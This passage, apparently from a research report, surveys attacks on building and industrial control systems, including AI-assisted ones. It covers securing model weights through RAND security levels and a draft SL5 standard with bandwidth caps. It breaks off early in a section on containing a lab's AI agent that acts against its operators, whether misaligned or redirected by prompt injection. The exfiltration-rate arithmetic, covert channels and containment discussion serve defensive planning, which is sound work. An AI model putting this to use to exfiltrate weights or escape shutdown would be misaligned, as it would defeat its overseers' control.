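Success on a test network probably overstates how well an agent would do against an alert defender, because a test network may have nobody watching it, while staff at a well-run site could cut an intruder off partway. An agent that tries many things quickly tends to leave traces. Forescout suggests looking for repeated crashes and unexpected outgoing traffic, and its own test produced many crashes.

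Many real sites, however, have no alert defender. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring their operational equipment. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but the cases also suggest that monitoring is weak. The German office building's controls kept no logs, and the intruder at Johnson Controls had access for nearly eight months. An unmonitored test lab may be a fair model of an ordinary building but a poor model of a data center with a good security team.

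Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since customers who fear AI attacks are more likely to buy its products and services. It announced a "Counter AI" product with its September report on AI attackers, and its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the company's services for protecting industrial systems. This is a reason for another organization to repeat the OT tests, but the results are plausible given what the models do on IT networks and what the Mexican intruder did with an older model.

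Doc McConnell of the security vendor Finite State, a former branch chief at CISA, takes a more modest view of what AI changes, telling Alspach that much of what has happened in OT "does not require anything particularly novel" and that AI mainly lets attackers carry out ordinary attacks faster and in greater numbers. The dispute is more about which of the models' abilities matters than about what they can do. If McConnell is right, a lab should worry more about default passwords and forgotten connections than about ingenious agents, because far more attackers will try them.

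*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, argues that critical services should prepare to keep running through an attack. It is based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and cites a survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. Data center technicians can often run the cooling by hand for a night, but a lab should find out whether its technicians could do it for a week.

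### Obscurity as a lost defense

The obscurity of industrial systems helped protect them, although defenders never chose it as a security measure. In an older policy brief, *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul attributed the difficulty of attacking these systems partly to their distinct structures and proprietary protocols. Among other changes, they expected machine learning to "make the good attackers better" by reducing their failures. Samuel Linares of the consulting company Accenture now goes further, telling Alspach that the new models can guide even someone who knows nothing about OT into doing very dangerous things.

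LLMs have also changed the economics of attacking rare control systems. Some systems exist in only a dozen copies, and few attackers would spend weeks learning one they might never meet again. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that this no longer matters when the effort comes to "$3 and three minutes with an LLM." Forescout's final stage cost $535.74, nearly 180 times as much, and took about 170 times as long. Wieczorek was speaking loosely, but the gap shows how much the cost depends on the task, since reading about a device is easier than building an attack on it. Even the higher amount is small for a government or a criminal group.

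This weakens a common excuse for leaving old equipment unpatched. Forescout had earlier shown that an attacker could use the same flaw to override the safety system of a movable bridge, but it advised most organizations not to make such attacks a high priority because they took so much expertise. It now says that "hard to exploit" is becoming a weaker reason to postpone a fix. A lab that accepted a flaw in its chiller controls a few years ago because it was hard to exploit should reconsider that decision.

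Defenders can use the same knowledge. Wieczorek said that AI agents make it practical to design protections for a system with only 12 copies in the world, work that no security company would have found profitable before. But models make mistakes about industrial equipment. Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* describes labeling each of a model's conclusions as observed, inferred or assumed, and sending any prediction that something will blow up to a licensed engineer. An attacker can tolerate more errors than a defender, unless an error gives the attack away.

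Some obscurity remains, because a model's training covers products better than it covers individual buildings. A model can learn from manuals how a make of controller works, but not which of six pumps cools the training chips in a particular hall, or how long the hall can do without it. An attacker has to learn that on site or from drawings, and Stuxnet's developers needed a separate program to map Natanz first. Labs can still protect this information, although many of the controllers in TrendAI's survey exposed room names. A lab could replace the names with codes, but technicians would then need the list at hand when responding to an alarm.

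## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main cases in date order. A demonstration is the work of researchers or testers, and a claim is something hackers announced that nobody has confirmed. The table omits the two data center accidents of 2025 because no attacker caused them.

| Year | System | Role | What failed | How it came to light | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
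| 2009–10 | Centrifuge controllers, Natanz (Stuxnet) | Damage | Air gap, which people carried malware across | Security researchers found the program | Incident |
| 2013 | BMS, Google's Sydney office | Information, possible damage | Missing patch, open to the internet | Researchers told Google | Demonstration |
| 2013 | Refrigeration contractor's login, Target | None shown | Segmentation, response to alerts | Justice Department told Target | Incident |
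| 2017 | Door controllers, Google | Way in | Same encryption key in every device | Google's own engineer | Demonstration |
| 2021 | Verkada cameras | Information | One support account for all customers | A news outlet asked for comment | Incident |
| 2021 | Lights and heating, German office | Damage | Probably a forgotten internet connection | Devices stopped responding | Incident |
| 2023 | Supplier's office computers, Johnson Controls | Information, possibly | Not public | The company noticed after nearly eight months | Incident |
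| 2024 | Ecovacs robot vacuums | Information | Reused passwords, software flaws or both | Intruders shouted at the owners | Incident |
| 2025 | Webcam, unnamed company (Akira) | Base for ransomware | Monitoring, segmentation | Responders' investigation | Incident |
| 2025 | Unitree robots | Information, possible way in | Same encryption keys in every robot | Researchers | Demonstration |
| 2026 | Industrial gateway, Monterrey water utility | None shown | Not public | A security company recovered the intruder's files | Incident |
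| 2026 | UPS devices (Killnet) | Damage, if true | Not known | Hackers announced it | Claim |
| 2026 | PLCs, US utilities | Damage | Controllers open to the internet | Operators lost control of equipment | Incident |
| 2026 | Freezers, Israeli food plant | Damage | Safety limits that hackers could change | Printed threats and smoke | Incident |
| 2026 | Roadside cameras, Netherlands | Information | Not public | Dutch intelligence warned the owners | Incident |
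| 2026 | One WAGO controller (Forescout) | Damage | Flaw in its software | Forescout's own test | Demonstration |
| 2026 | Refrigeration, Europe | Damage | Controllers online, with old software or default passwords | Rising temperatures and fires | Incident |
| 2026 | Test network (Booz Allen) | Damage | Defenses between networks | Booz Allen's own test | Demonstration |

In ten of the twelve incidents, the victims learned of the attack from outsiders, the intruders or malfunctioning equipment. The French blood service is the clearest example of a victim that caught an attack on its equipment before it did serious harm.

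### Theft and sabotage

In none of the twelve incidents is an intruder confirmed to have started in a building system and moved from there to the computers that held the data. The thieves who stole from Target used a billing login. The Akira group copied its victim's files before it touched the webcam, and the Verkada intruders ran commands on some customers' cameras but apparently went no further. The evidence that building equipment can be a way in comes from tests, such as the one on Google's door controllers and the one in which Verizon's testers reached Target's cash registers from a deli scale.

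In the sabotage cases, by contrast, the facility system was essential. An attacker has to control a freezer to spoil the food in it, but can usually steal a company's files through an ordinary office account. Cameras are an exception among the theft cases because their pictures are worth stealing. The Verkada intruders and the Russian service in the Netherlands did not need to go beyond the cameras to get what they wanted.

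An organization worried mainly about theft should therefore be careful about spending heavily to protect its chillers while its supplier portal stays weak. The evidence for protecting chillers is much stronger when the concern is interruption.

### Chosen victims and easy ones

Most of the attackers seem to have chosen targets that were easy to reach. CISA's *Defending OT Operations Against Ongoing Pro-Russia Hacktivist Activity* describes hackers who mostly use unsophisticated techniques to cause a nuisance, though they can do physical harm where equipment is badly set up. Capable attackers also pick easy targets. The October refrigeration attack, which France attributed to an Iranian military unit, hit butchers and grocery stores whose controllers anyone could find online.

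Stuxnet is the only incident in the table in which the attackers clearly spent years on one isolated site. Russia also chose the Dutch cameras deliberately, but for their view of a road, and nothing public suggests that they were hard to break into.

Taking a controller off the internet protects it from attackers who search for exposed devices, and it would probably have spared many of the French stores. It is less effective against an attacker who wants one particular building, because that attacker will look for another route, such as the integrator's account or an employee. The record has a lot of evidence about the first kind of attacker and very little about the second.

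### What the public record leaves out

These cases are not a random sample, so the counts above don't show how common each kind of attack is. Sabotage is overrepresented because its damage, such as the spoiled food from a wrecked freezer, is hard to miss. Copying a file through a building system may leave no trace, especially if the system keeps no logs. The German building's controls kept no logs, and the flaw in Google's door controllers let a person in without a log entry.

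The lack of a confirmed theft through a building system is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, but it still suggests that this route is rare. Investigators trace many data thefts to their starting point, and if building systems were a common one, at least one well-documented case would probably be public by now. Published cases are not enough to estimate how rare the route is.

Some cases are public because the attackers wanted publicity. The Verkada intruders contacted the press, Killnet made an announcement, and the people who took over robot vacuums shouted through them. The cases don't include attackers who wanted to avoid notice. Researchers also tend to study products they can afford, which is one reason so many published robot flaws are in Unitree's products.

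Stories about unusual attacks also spread more easily. Running ransomware from an office server is routine, but a group that ran it from a webcam gave S-RM something unusual to report. People likewise remember the Target breach for its connection to air conditioning rather than for the stolen billing password.

Intrusion attempts that a firewall stops are rarely reported, so a list of break-ins makes segmentation look less effective than it is. No AI lab appears in the table, but a lab that found such a break-in would have several reasons not to disclose it.

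### Contractors and suppliers

Contractors and suppliers created a different problem in each of three cases. Target gave a contractor a login, Verkada's customers relied on its central service, and Johnson Controls kept information about its customers' buildings. Published guidance covers contractor logins better than the other two problems.

Its main remedy is brokered access, which *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026) explains. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that guidance with CISA, the FBI and other agencies. An integrator's technician logs in to a broker, an intermediary computer on a buffer network between the building's controls and the outside. The broker relays the technician's commands to the controller, so the controller never connects directly to the internet. The owner can require two-factor authentication at the broker,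 record what the technician does, and open the connection only when there is work to do.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) suggests timers that end access automatically, advance notice to the staff who run the equipment, and labels on the connection hardware so that staff can unplug it quickly. It also notes that an owner who removes a permanent connection may have to renegotiate a support contract, such as one that promises help over that connection within 15 minutes at any hour. The broker also needs protection, since an intruder who takes it over can reach everything behind it.

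The US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, is stricter about what contractors plug in. Its *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, which follows a July 2025 directive, allows only government-supplied equipment to connect to the department's operational technology unless someone with command authority approves an exception. That rule would keep out a contractor's infected laptop like the one Langner blamed for Stuxnet's spread.

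None of this would have stopped the Target intruders, because their login led to a billing system, not to refrigeration equipment. A broker would not have protected Verkada's customers either, since their cameras connected outward to the manufacturer. Stouffer and colleagues recommend making the rules for outgoing connections as strict as those for incoming ones. Such a rule could limit a camera to its manufacturer's servers but would not help if intruders controlled those servers.

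NCSC can offer little advice on stored building plans beyond telling buyers to consider how a supplier handles their designs. Buyers can easily ask a supplier about this, but they have few ways to check the answer.

### Equipment that nobody watched or owned

The webcam that Akira used was unmonitored, nobody had installed the patch at Google's Sydney office, and everyone had forgotten the device from the construction phase in the German building. The standard remedy is an inventory of every device. The Department of War tells its organizations to build a central inventory, by hand if necessary, and to check it periodically.

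A thorough device inventory is expensive. CISA acknowledges that specialized inventory tools may cost too much to install on every part of a network, and suggests placing sensors where they cover the largest or most important parts. This is a reasonable compromise, but a forgotten device is most likely to be in a part nobody considered important. Automated tools also miss equipment that doesn't use IP addresses, so someone may have to walk through the building and check the wiring.

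Listing a building's devices is cheaper during construction. At the National Academies workshop, Joe Bush of the Army Corps of Engineers said the military's framework calls for the make, model and firmware version of each device, along with every other device it communicates with. He added that such specifications are only as good as their enforcement, and that the whole US building industry struggles to enforce them.

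An organization that has an inventory still has to assign responsibility for what is on it. NCSC recommends a written business case for each new connection, with a named senior person who owns the risk. In a leased office, the landlord and tenant would have to agree in the lease who that person is.

Monitoring should be easier for building equipment than for office computers. Stouffer and colleagues note that OT traffic is repetitive and predictable, so anything unusual stands out. If a camera that has only ever sent video to a recorder starts changing files on a server, the monitoring system should raise an alarm. But someone who understands the equipment has to help interpret the alarms, and facilities teams may not have anyone to spare. NCSC warns that sites sometimes turn off monitoring rules during maintenance to avoid false alarms, and that an attacker could disguise an intrusion as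 maintenance.

### Separate networks and a way to disconnect them

Weak segmentation let a small break-in at Target become a large one and let Akira attack a server from a camera. Stouffer and colleagues recommend keeping OT and corporate networks apart, partly because they have different needs. For example, a chiller controller doesn't need the email and web access that office staff do.

Two networks may not be enough. In an NCSC example, a contractor who connects to a flat network (one with no internal divisions) can reach every device on it. With finer divisions, a temperature sensor could communicate only with its own controller. CISA also advises against linking the login systems of IT and OT, so that an office administrator's stolen password does not work on the cooling controls.

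Separation is useful during an attack only if staff can do it quickly. The Department of War requires its organizations to be able to disconnect OT from their other networks, to test this regularly, and to keep the networks apart until they have dealt with the incident. Testing before an attack is likely to reveal unexpected problems, such as a cooling system that stops because it can no longer reach a license server in the office.

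The military rules are mandatory only for the department's systems. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and NCSC describes its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. A private company can ignore all of them unless a regulator, customer or insurer insists.

### Patching equipment that cannot stop

Operators object that a patch can cause the outage it is supposed to prevent. Stouffer and colleagues largely concede this in the guidance, writing that a patch may remove a vulnerability but introduce a greater risk to production or safety, or make a control program lose some of its functions.

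Besides testing and planned outages, they recommend having a way to undo each patch and putting a protective device in front of vulnerable equipment until the patch is installed. They also suggest prioritizing equipment in the buffer network. NCSC similarly argues for investing in modern firewalls at the boundary, which staff can update without interrupting the machinery behind them.

Google's Sydney office and many of the French stores had unpatched controllers on the internet. Their owners could have protected them from strangers by disconnecting them, without risking a bad update. A data center with a spare chiller can also update one chiller while the others carry the load, as long as the chillers don't all depend on the same controller.

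The reply is weaker against someone who is already on the building's network. NCSC regards segmentation around outdated equipment as temporary and wants owners to set a date for replacing it. It uses "self-established obsolescence" for devices that still get updates their owners choose not to install. An operator may have a good reason not to install them, but should not expect a firewall to make up for it indefinitely.

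### Running the equipment by hand

When operators can't trust the controls, they need another way to keep the building running. NCSC asks owners whether they have a clear and tested procedure for this, and Stouffer and colleagues advise that incident plans cover manual operation and extra staff to check readings in person. They also recommend keeping spares of critical parts that are hard to get. The Israeli food plant stopped for over a week while it waited for parts from abroad.

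People can take over only if they hear about the problem in time. Stouffer and colleagues suggest setting a temperature alarm to go off earlier where staff will take longer to respond. For a room of AI chips that can overheat within minutes, the alarm may have to go off at a temperature that is still harmless, which would cause more false alarms.

Designers can reduce the need for quick action by choosing what the equipment does when it loses power or its network. Bush calls this graceful failure. In military buildings in Texas, the cooling valves stay fully open when the power fails to keep the building cool, while in Fairbanks, Alaska, they close so that it doesn't get too cold. Data centers may need cooling even in winter, so one in Alaska might well need valves that stay open. Choosing how the valves fail protects against a lost connection, but not against an intruder who sends a valid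 command to close them.

### How a one-way link works

A one-way link lets readings leave the building's controls without letting commands in. The most secure version is a data diode, a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fiber connects a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The sending side has no sensor and the receiving side has no light source, so no software setting can reverse the flow.

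Suppose the BMS server records 27°C in a server room. A computer on the building's side of the diode sends the reading to a computer on the office side, which stores it in a copy of the BMS server's records, where office staff can look it up. An intruder on the office network could read or falsify the copy, but could not use the link to change the set point or turn off a fan.

Ordinary network connections need replies, if only to confirm that data arrived. A diode can't carry them, so the computers on each side have to run software that works without confirmation. The sender cannot detect whether a reading got through, and the receiver cannot request it again. Designers compensate by sending data more than once or adding information that lets the receiver repair errors.

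NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. It does not check whether a temperature reading is true or keep readings secret once they are out. It also does not carry the integrator's remote maintenance. If the owner keeps a second, two-way connection for maintenance, an intruder can use it to bypass the diode.

The link also helps in an emergency. According to NCSC, staff can cut every other connection and still see the equipment's readings, though they should check that these fall within a believable range.

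### The demand for live data

Data center operators also object that they need live data from the building to run it efficiently. *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (O'Brien, 2026), written for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, sets out their case. AI chips increase the demand for power and cooling in each rack, so operators want to know how much spare capacity they have at any moment. Many find it increasingly hard to justify keeping IT and OT data apart.

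O'Brien writes that genuine air gaps seldom exist outside high-security settings such as military sites, and that operators often cross the ones they have with USB drives, remote access portals and links between programs. Live data increases the risk, because a connection that someone used to open weekly or quarterly now has to stay open all the time.

A one-way link, or data diode, works well for monitoring. O'Brien describes a global data center operator that is exploring diodes as a way to see the spare power and cooling at all its sites and move computing work accordingly. The readings flow out, and the decisions affect only the computers. Diodes cost money and limit what software an operator can use, but they provide live readings without sacrificing safety.

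They do not work where software has to adjust the cooling itself. In March 2026 the cooling software company Phaidra and three partners, including Nvidia, reported a trial in which AI predicted the chips' heat and sent cooling to them before it rose. They said the system cut temperature spikes by 75 to 80 percent and responded in under 10 seconds, compared with three to five minutes for the cooling equipment's own controls. O'Brien expects such a system to need a continuous two-way connection, because it has to read temperatures and send new settings back.

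NCSC advises against installing two diodes, one in each direction, if ordinary software on the protected side handles the incoming data, because a malicious message can then attack that software. It prefers hardware that checks the structure of each message before letting it in. Such hardware would still let through a correctly formatted command to set a harmful temperature.

In the trial, the cooling equipment went back to its normal controls if the AI failed. This fallback protects against an outage but not against an intruder who keeps the AI running and changes its instructions. An operator who wants the extra efficiency has to accept a path for commands into the cooling system, and should therefore fit hard-wired limits that no command sent over that path can change.

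## What the cases mean for securing model weights

No public case shows anyone stealing model weights through a building's cooling, cameras or door controls. A lab still has to decide how much effort to spend on preventing such a theft, which depends on what other methods a thief could use. RAND listed 38 methods in 2024, after interviewing more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It included a method only if it found evidence of real use or enough of the experts vouched for the method.

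### Buildings among RAND's 38 methods

Only one of the 38 methods, which RAND calls evasion of physical access control systems, is specifically about facility networks. It covers hacking the digital locks, cameras and alarms that keep people out. RAND's examples are the Verkada breach and several flaws in hotel locks. One lock manufacturer refused for months to pay for the new circuit boards its customers needed, so Google's trouble with its door boards was not unusual. RAND points out that the Verkada intruders could have looked for the cameras' blind spots or switched cameras off during a break-in, though they did neither.

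Building equipment also falls under broader methods, such as attacks through the equipment and services a lab buys, which in RAND's account include even the wiring in the walls. RAND's only building example for this method is Target. It writes that the intruders got in through the retailer's heating and cooling system, which the evidence doesn't support. Elsewhere in the same report, RAND describes the case more accurately as misuse of a contractor's access. RAND adds that national security experts consider low-tech infrastructure "rife with such vulnerabilities." The exposure surveys suggest they are right, but don't show that anyone has used these vulnerabilities for theft.

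Other broad methods that could involve a building are stealing from a supplier that holds a lab's information, entering as a cleaner or repair worker, and eavesdropping with hidden cameras or microphones. On a generous count, facility systems could play a part in about eight of the 38 methods. The rest, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a flaw in AI software, would work the same way in any building.

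A count of methods does not measure how often thieves use each one. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches, almost 12 percent of which had some physical element. That category may be much wider than break-ins and probably includes many lost or stolen laptops.

### What RAND expects of a building

RAND's five security levels include measures for the building as well as for computers and staff. Each level adds to the ones below it.

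| Level | Main measures that affect the building |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights mostly in a cloud provider's guarded data center |
| SL2 | Guards, alarms and cameras in offices, which the landlord may run; badge readers that the lab itself owns for secure areas |
| SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between public areas and the servers; frequent searches for intruders and unauthorized devices |
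| SL4 | A separate room for the weights at the very least, out of view of windows, with no phones or laptops nearby |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |

At SL3 the landlord loses its role in guarding the servers. RAND wants the lab or a high-end security company to do it instead.

SL3 also requires every device on the lab's network, including thermostats and printers, to meet the lab's security policies before it can connect, and no device may hold a password or key that it doesn't need. Those policies may call for monitoring software and encryption. A thermostat that accepts only a four-character PIN can't comply, so in practice the rule pushes labs to put building controls on a separate network. This helps protect the weights, but RAND says little about who should then be responsible for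 that network.

RAND's measures for securing model weights address theft, so a lab could meet them and still lose a week of training if someone stopped its chillers.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Model weights are harder to steal because they are so large, but a lab's research ideas don't have that protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

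Some of the most valuable insights are short, such as the attention mechanism central to today's language models. Participants in the RAND team's workshop said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An insight can also leak through what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "an observed screen."

The list has 44 attack methods, most of them carried over from the 2024 report. Six are specific to stealing insights, and three of those involve watching or listening: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. A hacked office camera can therefore be enough to steal insights, while in a theft of weights it could only be one step, for example by showing a door code.

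The recommended building measures quickly become demanding. At the third of five levels, a lab should stop outsiders from seeing in through its windows. At the fourth, it needs soundproof rooms, shielding against radio signals and a way to detect unapproved connected devices, such as a forgotten webcam. At the fifth, some staff might live on site.

The 20 experts the team consulted disagreed about whether these measures are worthwhile. Some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproofing and shielding justified their cost, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential. The intelligence experts may know of operations that never became public, but they may also be recommending what they are used to. The public cases don't settle the question, because none of the known camera intruders is confirmed to have taken a research idea.

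Stolen weights are ready to run, but a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The likely thieves of a training method are therefore rival labs, governments and anyone who hopes to sell to them.

### The rooms in the draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's outline of SL5 into requirements that an architect could start to work from. The draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the task force notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document, and their involvement does not mean that either company's buildings meet the standard.

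The attacker in the draft is a state that puts the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion into one operation. To defend against this attacker, the lab does its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which may link several sites over encrypted lines but has no connection to anything else. That network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated parts where systems have direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit within one facility. Only tested and digitally signed programs may run in an enclave, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively.

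All of this equipment sits in what the draft calls Red Zones. They follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle secret intelligence:

- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. There are no windows unless safety codes demand them.
- Openings for ventilation, power and fire suppression must not weaken the barrier.
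- Special equipment conditions the power supply so that nobody can learn about the computers' work from the power line.
- Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, and all equipment is wired.
- People enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, which admits one authorized person at a time.
- At least two authorized people are present whenever anyone is inside.

A sealed room still depends on facility systems. The draft calls for motion detectors inside and sensors at every entrance, and the interlocking doors need a controller. If that controller had the flaw Tomaschik found in Google's system, the thick walls would do little to stop someone with access to the door network.

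Maintenance is also awkward, because a technician repairing a cooling unit needs a fully vetted escort the whole time, and the escort has to log the technician's work. RAND's SL4 is stricter and prohibits outside companies from ever entering the protected area. A lab can avoid many of these visits by putting pumps, valves and their controllers outside that area, but not all of them, because dense AI servers often need cooling equipment close to the chips.

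The air gap also needs testing. Many secret government networks run automatic checks for accidental connections to the internet, and one expert told RAND that such networks had unintended communications about 300 times a year. RAND recommends similar tests from SL4 upward, using software that tries to send a message out of the network.

### How a limit on outgoing data works

The draft assumes that an intruder may get into a weight enclave anyway. Its last line of defense is hardware that can't send more than a fixed amount of data out of the enclave per second. No software command can raise that limit, so it works even if the intruder controls every computer in the enclave and nobody has noticed.

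Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection, common in offices, could move them in about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second the same transfer takes 93 days, and at 1 kilobit per second it takes 254 years.

A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND notes that models work reasonably well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The table includes that smaller target and two much smaller items.

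| Speed of the connection | 1 terabyte of weights | The same, ten times smaller | A page of text | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | Instant | Instant |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | Instant | Instant |
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | 25 years | 24 seconds | A quarter of a second |
| 1 bit per second | 254,000 years | 25,000 years | 7 hours | 4 minutes |

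At 1 megabit per second, the tenfold reduction could shorten a theft from about three months to the length of a long holiday. Thiergart and colleagues leave the figure to be set according to the size of the model and the attacker the lab has in mind.

RAND suggests that at SL4, all the connections together should carry no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size in a year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 13 kilobits per second, and a full theft would take 20 years. At SL5, RAND allows 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network by any means, including discs and paper. That is 12 times the SL4 limit for this model, and the two limits match only for a 12-terabyte model. The stricter SL4 limit would still apply to the network connections, because SL5 includes everything in SL4. But a lab that copied the monthly figure without considering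 the size of its model could set a weak cap.

### Whether a lab could work under the cap

A cap also slows legitimate work. The draft is mainly for labs that are close to having AI do their research, and in its design the AI's experiments run outside the enclave. Everything the model writes for those experiments counts against the cap.

A token is about four characters of text, so 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second without compression, enough for about 600 copies of a model each writing 50 tokens per second. A lab that ran 10,000 copies would need 16 megabits per second, and at that speed an attacker could copy out the terabyte in less than six days. Compressing the text would reduce the bandwidth needed, perhaps by a factor of a few, but would not remove the conflict.

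Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less output from the enclave. The lab can discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the answer, or combine many results into a summary. It can also send out a broad plan and let a less capable model outside the enclave fill in the details. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output the lab needs, and that otherwise the lab will need other controls.

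The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such caps. Some called them an incredibly useful protection with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, both sides could be right about different labs. A small team that studies one large model could work under a tight cap, but a company that serves millions of customers from the same servers could not. RAND exempts models in public use from full isolation at SL5.

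### Secrets small enough to escape

No practical cap protects a key or a page of notes, as the last columns of the table show. A key is a short number that unlocks encrypted data, and stealing it can matter as much as stealing the weights if the thief can also get an encrypted copy of them. RAND notes that attacks that pick up signals leaking from equipment can be fast enough to steal a key, although many experts think they are too slow to steal whole models.

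Researchers have also published many covert channels that cross an air gap, typically carrying a few bits to a few thousand bits per second. RAND cites several of them, but it also mentions 17 malware families that attacked air-gapped networks over 15 years, all of which relied on USB devices.

Keys therefore need protection of their own. The draft standard keeps them in a dedicated part of each AI chip that the rest of the server can't read. It also requires two people to approve sensitive operations, and suggests splitting secrets so that no one person holds enough to act alone. A lab can replace a key it believes has leaked, but that doesn't protect any encrypted copy a thief already has.

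A lab can't replace a leaked idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalization, dividing the research so that few people, rooms or computers hold all of it. An intruder who sees one screen would learn only part of the research.

### What the cap changes elsewhere in the building

If a cap makes the network too slow for a thief, they can carry the weights out by hand. A terabyte fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. The cap therefore makes doors, guards, searches and the badge system more important. RAND bans digital devices near the weights from SL4 up, and at SL5 any storage device that leaves the isolated network should hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

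The cap also complicates the off-site copies of checkpoints that would protect a lab from a fire like the one in Daejeon. At 1 megabit per second, a 1-terabyte copy would take three months to arrive. The draft requires larger transfers to be made on encrypted physical media. Someone would have to carry a drive out of the most secure room in the building every day or every week, past controls meant to stop people from removing drives. A lab could send copies less often, but it would then lose more work in a fire.

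The cap protects the weights only if it covers every connection, including those that serve the building's systems. A one-way link that sends out temperature readings protects the chillers, but it could also carry weights out, so the lab has to limit it too. Temperature readings need very little capacity. A thousand 4-byte readings every ten seconds come to about 3 kilobits per second, so a lab that knows the link exists can restrict it severely without affecting the cooling.

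### What the standards leave open

The draft SL5 standard has detailed rules for walls but not yet for the power, cooling and fire suppression systems behind them. Thiergart and colleagues list how to isolate these systems when several Red Zones share them as an open question. Two protected rooms might have separate networks and staff but get their chilled water from the same plant, so anyone who took over that plant's controls could stop the work in both. The draft will need to address this because it aims to keep models available as well as secret.

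Two other questions in the draft affect construction. One is whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The other is whether a lab's security chief can credibly certify the lab's own rooms. The draft allows this, but the government normally certifies rooms that hold state secrets.

Other standards do not fill the gap. NIST's draft SP 800-239, published in July 2026, leaves the OT in a facility to a later effort. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, concluded that existing standards are unfit for AI training. Most general OT guidance applies to a data center's chillers as well as to a factory's pumps, but it does not cover how the chillers' controls should relate to an enclave that must send out almost no data.

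Until someone writes that rule, a cautious lab could treat the controls for an enclave's cooling and power as part of what it is protecting. Each enclave would have its own controllers, on their own network, with no remote login for the integrator. This would cost more than sharing a plant, and repairs would take longer. A cheaper compromise is to share the chillers and pipes but give each enclave separate controls and hard-wired limits.

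### Facility networks beside the other routes

Facility networks matter less to the theft of weights than insiders, stolen credentials and software flaws. The experts in both RAND studies agreed that insiders are a major risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, careless staff and former employees. The public cases fit this pattern, since the Target and Verkada intruders both relied on stolen credentials. A lab where 500 people can access the weights would gain more from reducing that number than from replacing its thermostats. RAND's SL3 allows at most 50 people direct access to the weights, and only on an isolated network.

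RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, because each gap can be a separate path to the weights. If anyone on the office network can control the badge system, the lab has such a gap even if its passwords are good. The best-funded attackers will look for whatever the lab has neglected. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the operations they knew about had never become public, so the shortage of public cases is weaker evidence about states than about criminals.

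Facility networks matter less for securing model weights than for a lab's other security concerns, since cameras can expose research ideas and an intruder in the cooling controls can stop a training run.

The most useful measures for protecting the weights, such as putting building controls on a separate network and storing fewer credentials on them, are fairly cheap and would help against ordinary criminals as well as spies.

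Most labs don't need shielded rooms or separate cooling plants today, and experts disagree about whether they ever will. But adding a shielded enclosure to a working data center could mean shutting part of it down, whereas a lab can change its password rules in a week. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5, the highest security level, within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the building is ready. A lab designing a data center now has to decide how many openings the walls will have, and which rooms will share a chiller, before it knows whether it will need SL5. A lab that leases also needs its landlord's agreement.

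## What the cases mean for containing an AI agent inside the building

Unlike an outside thief, an AI agent that works for a lab is already running on the lab's computers. If it acts against its operators' wishes, the lab has to stop it and limit what it can reach in the meantime. Some ways of doing this depend on facility networks.

An agent might act this way because it is misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, or because it goes too far in pursuing a task they assigned. An outsider might also manipulate it, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads (prompt injection). In all these cases, the risk to the building depends mainly on what the agent can access.

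### How stopping an agent depends on the building

A lab would normally stop an agent with software, by ending its processes, canceling its passwords or blocking its network connections. Facility systems matter if staff can no longer trust those controls and have to cut the power or go to the machines in person.

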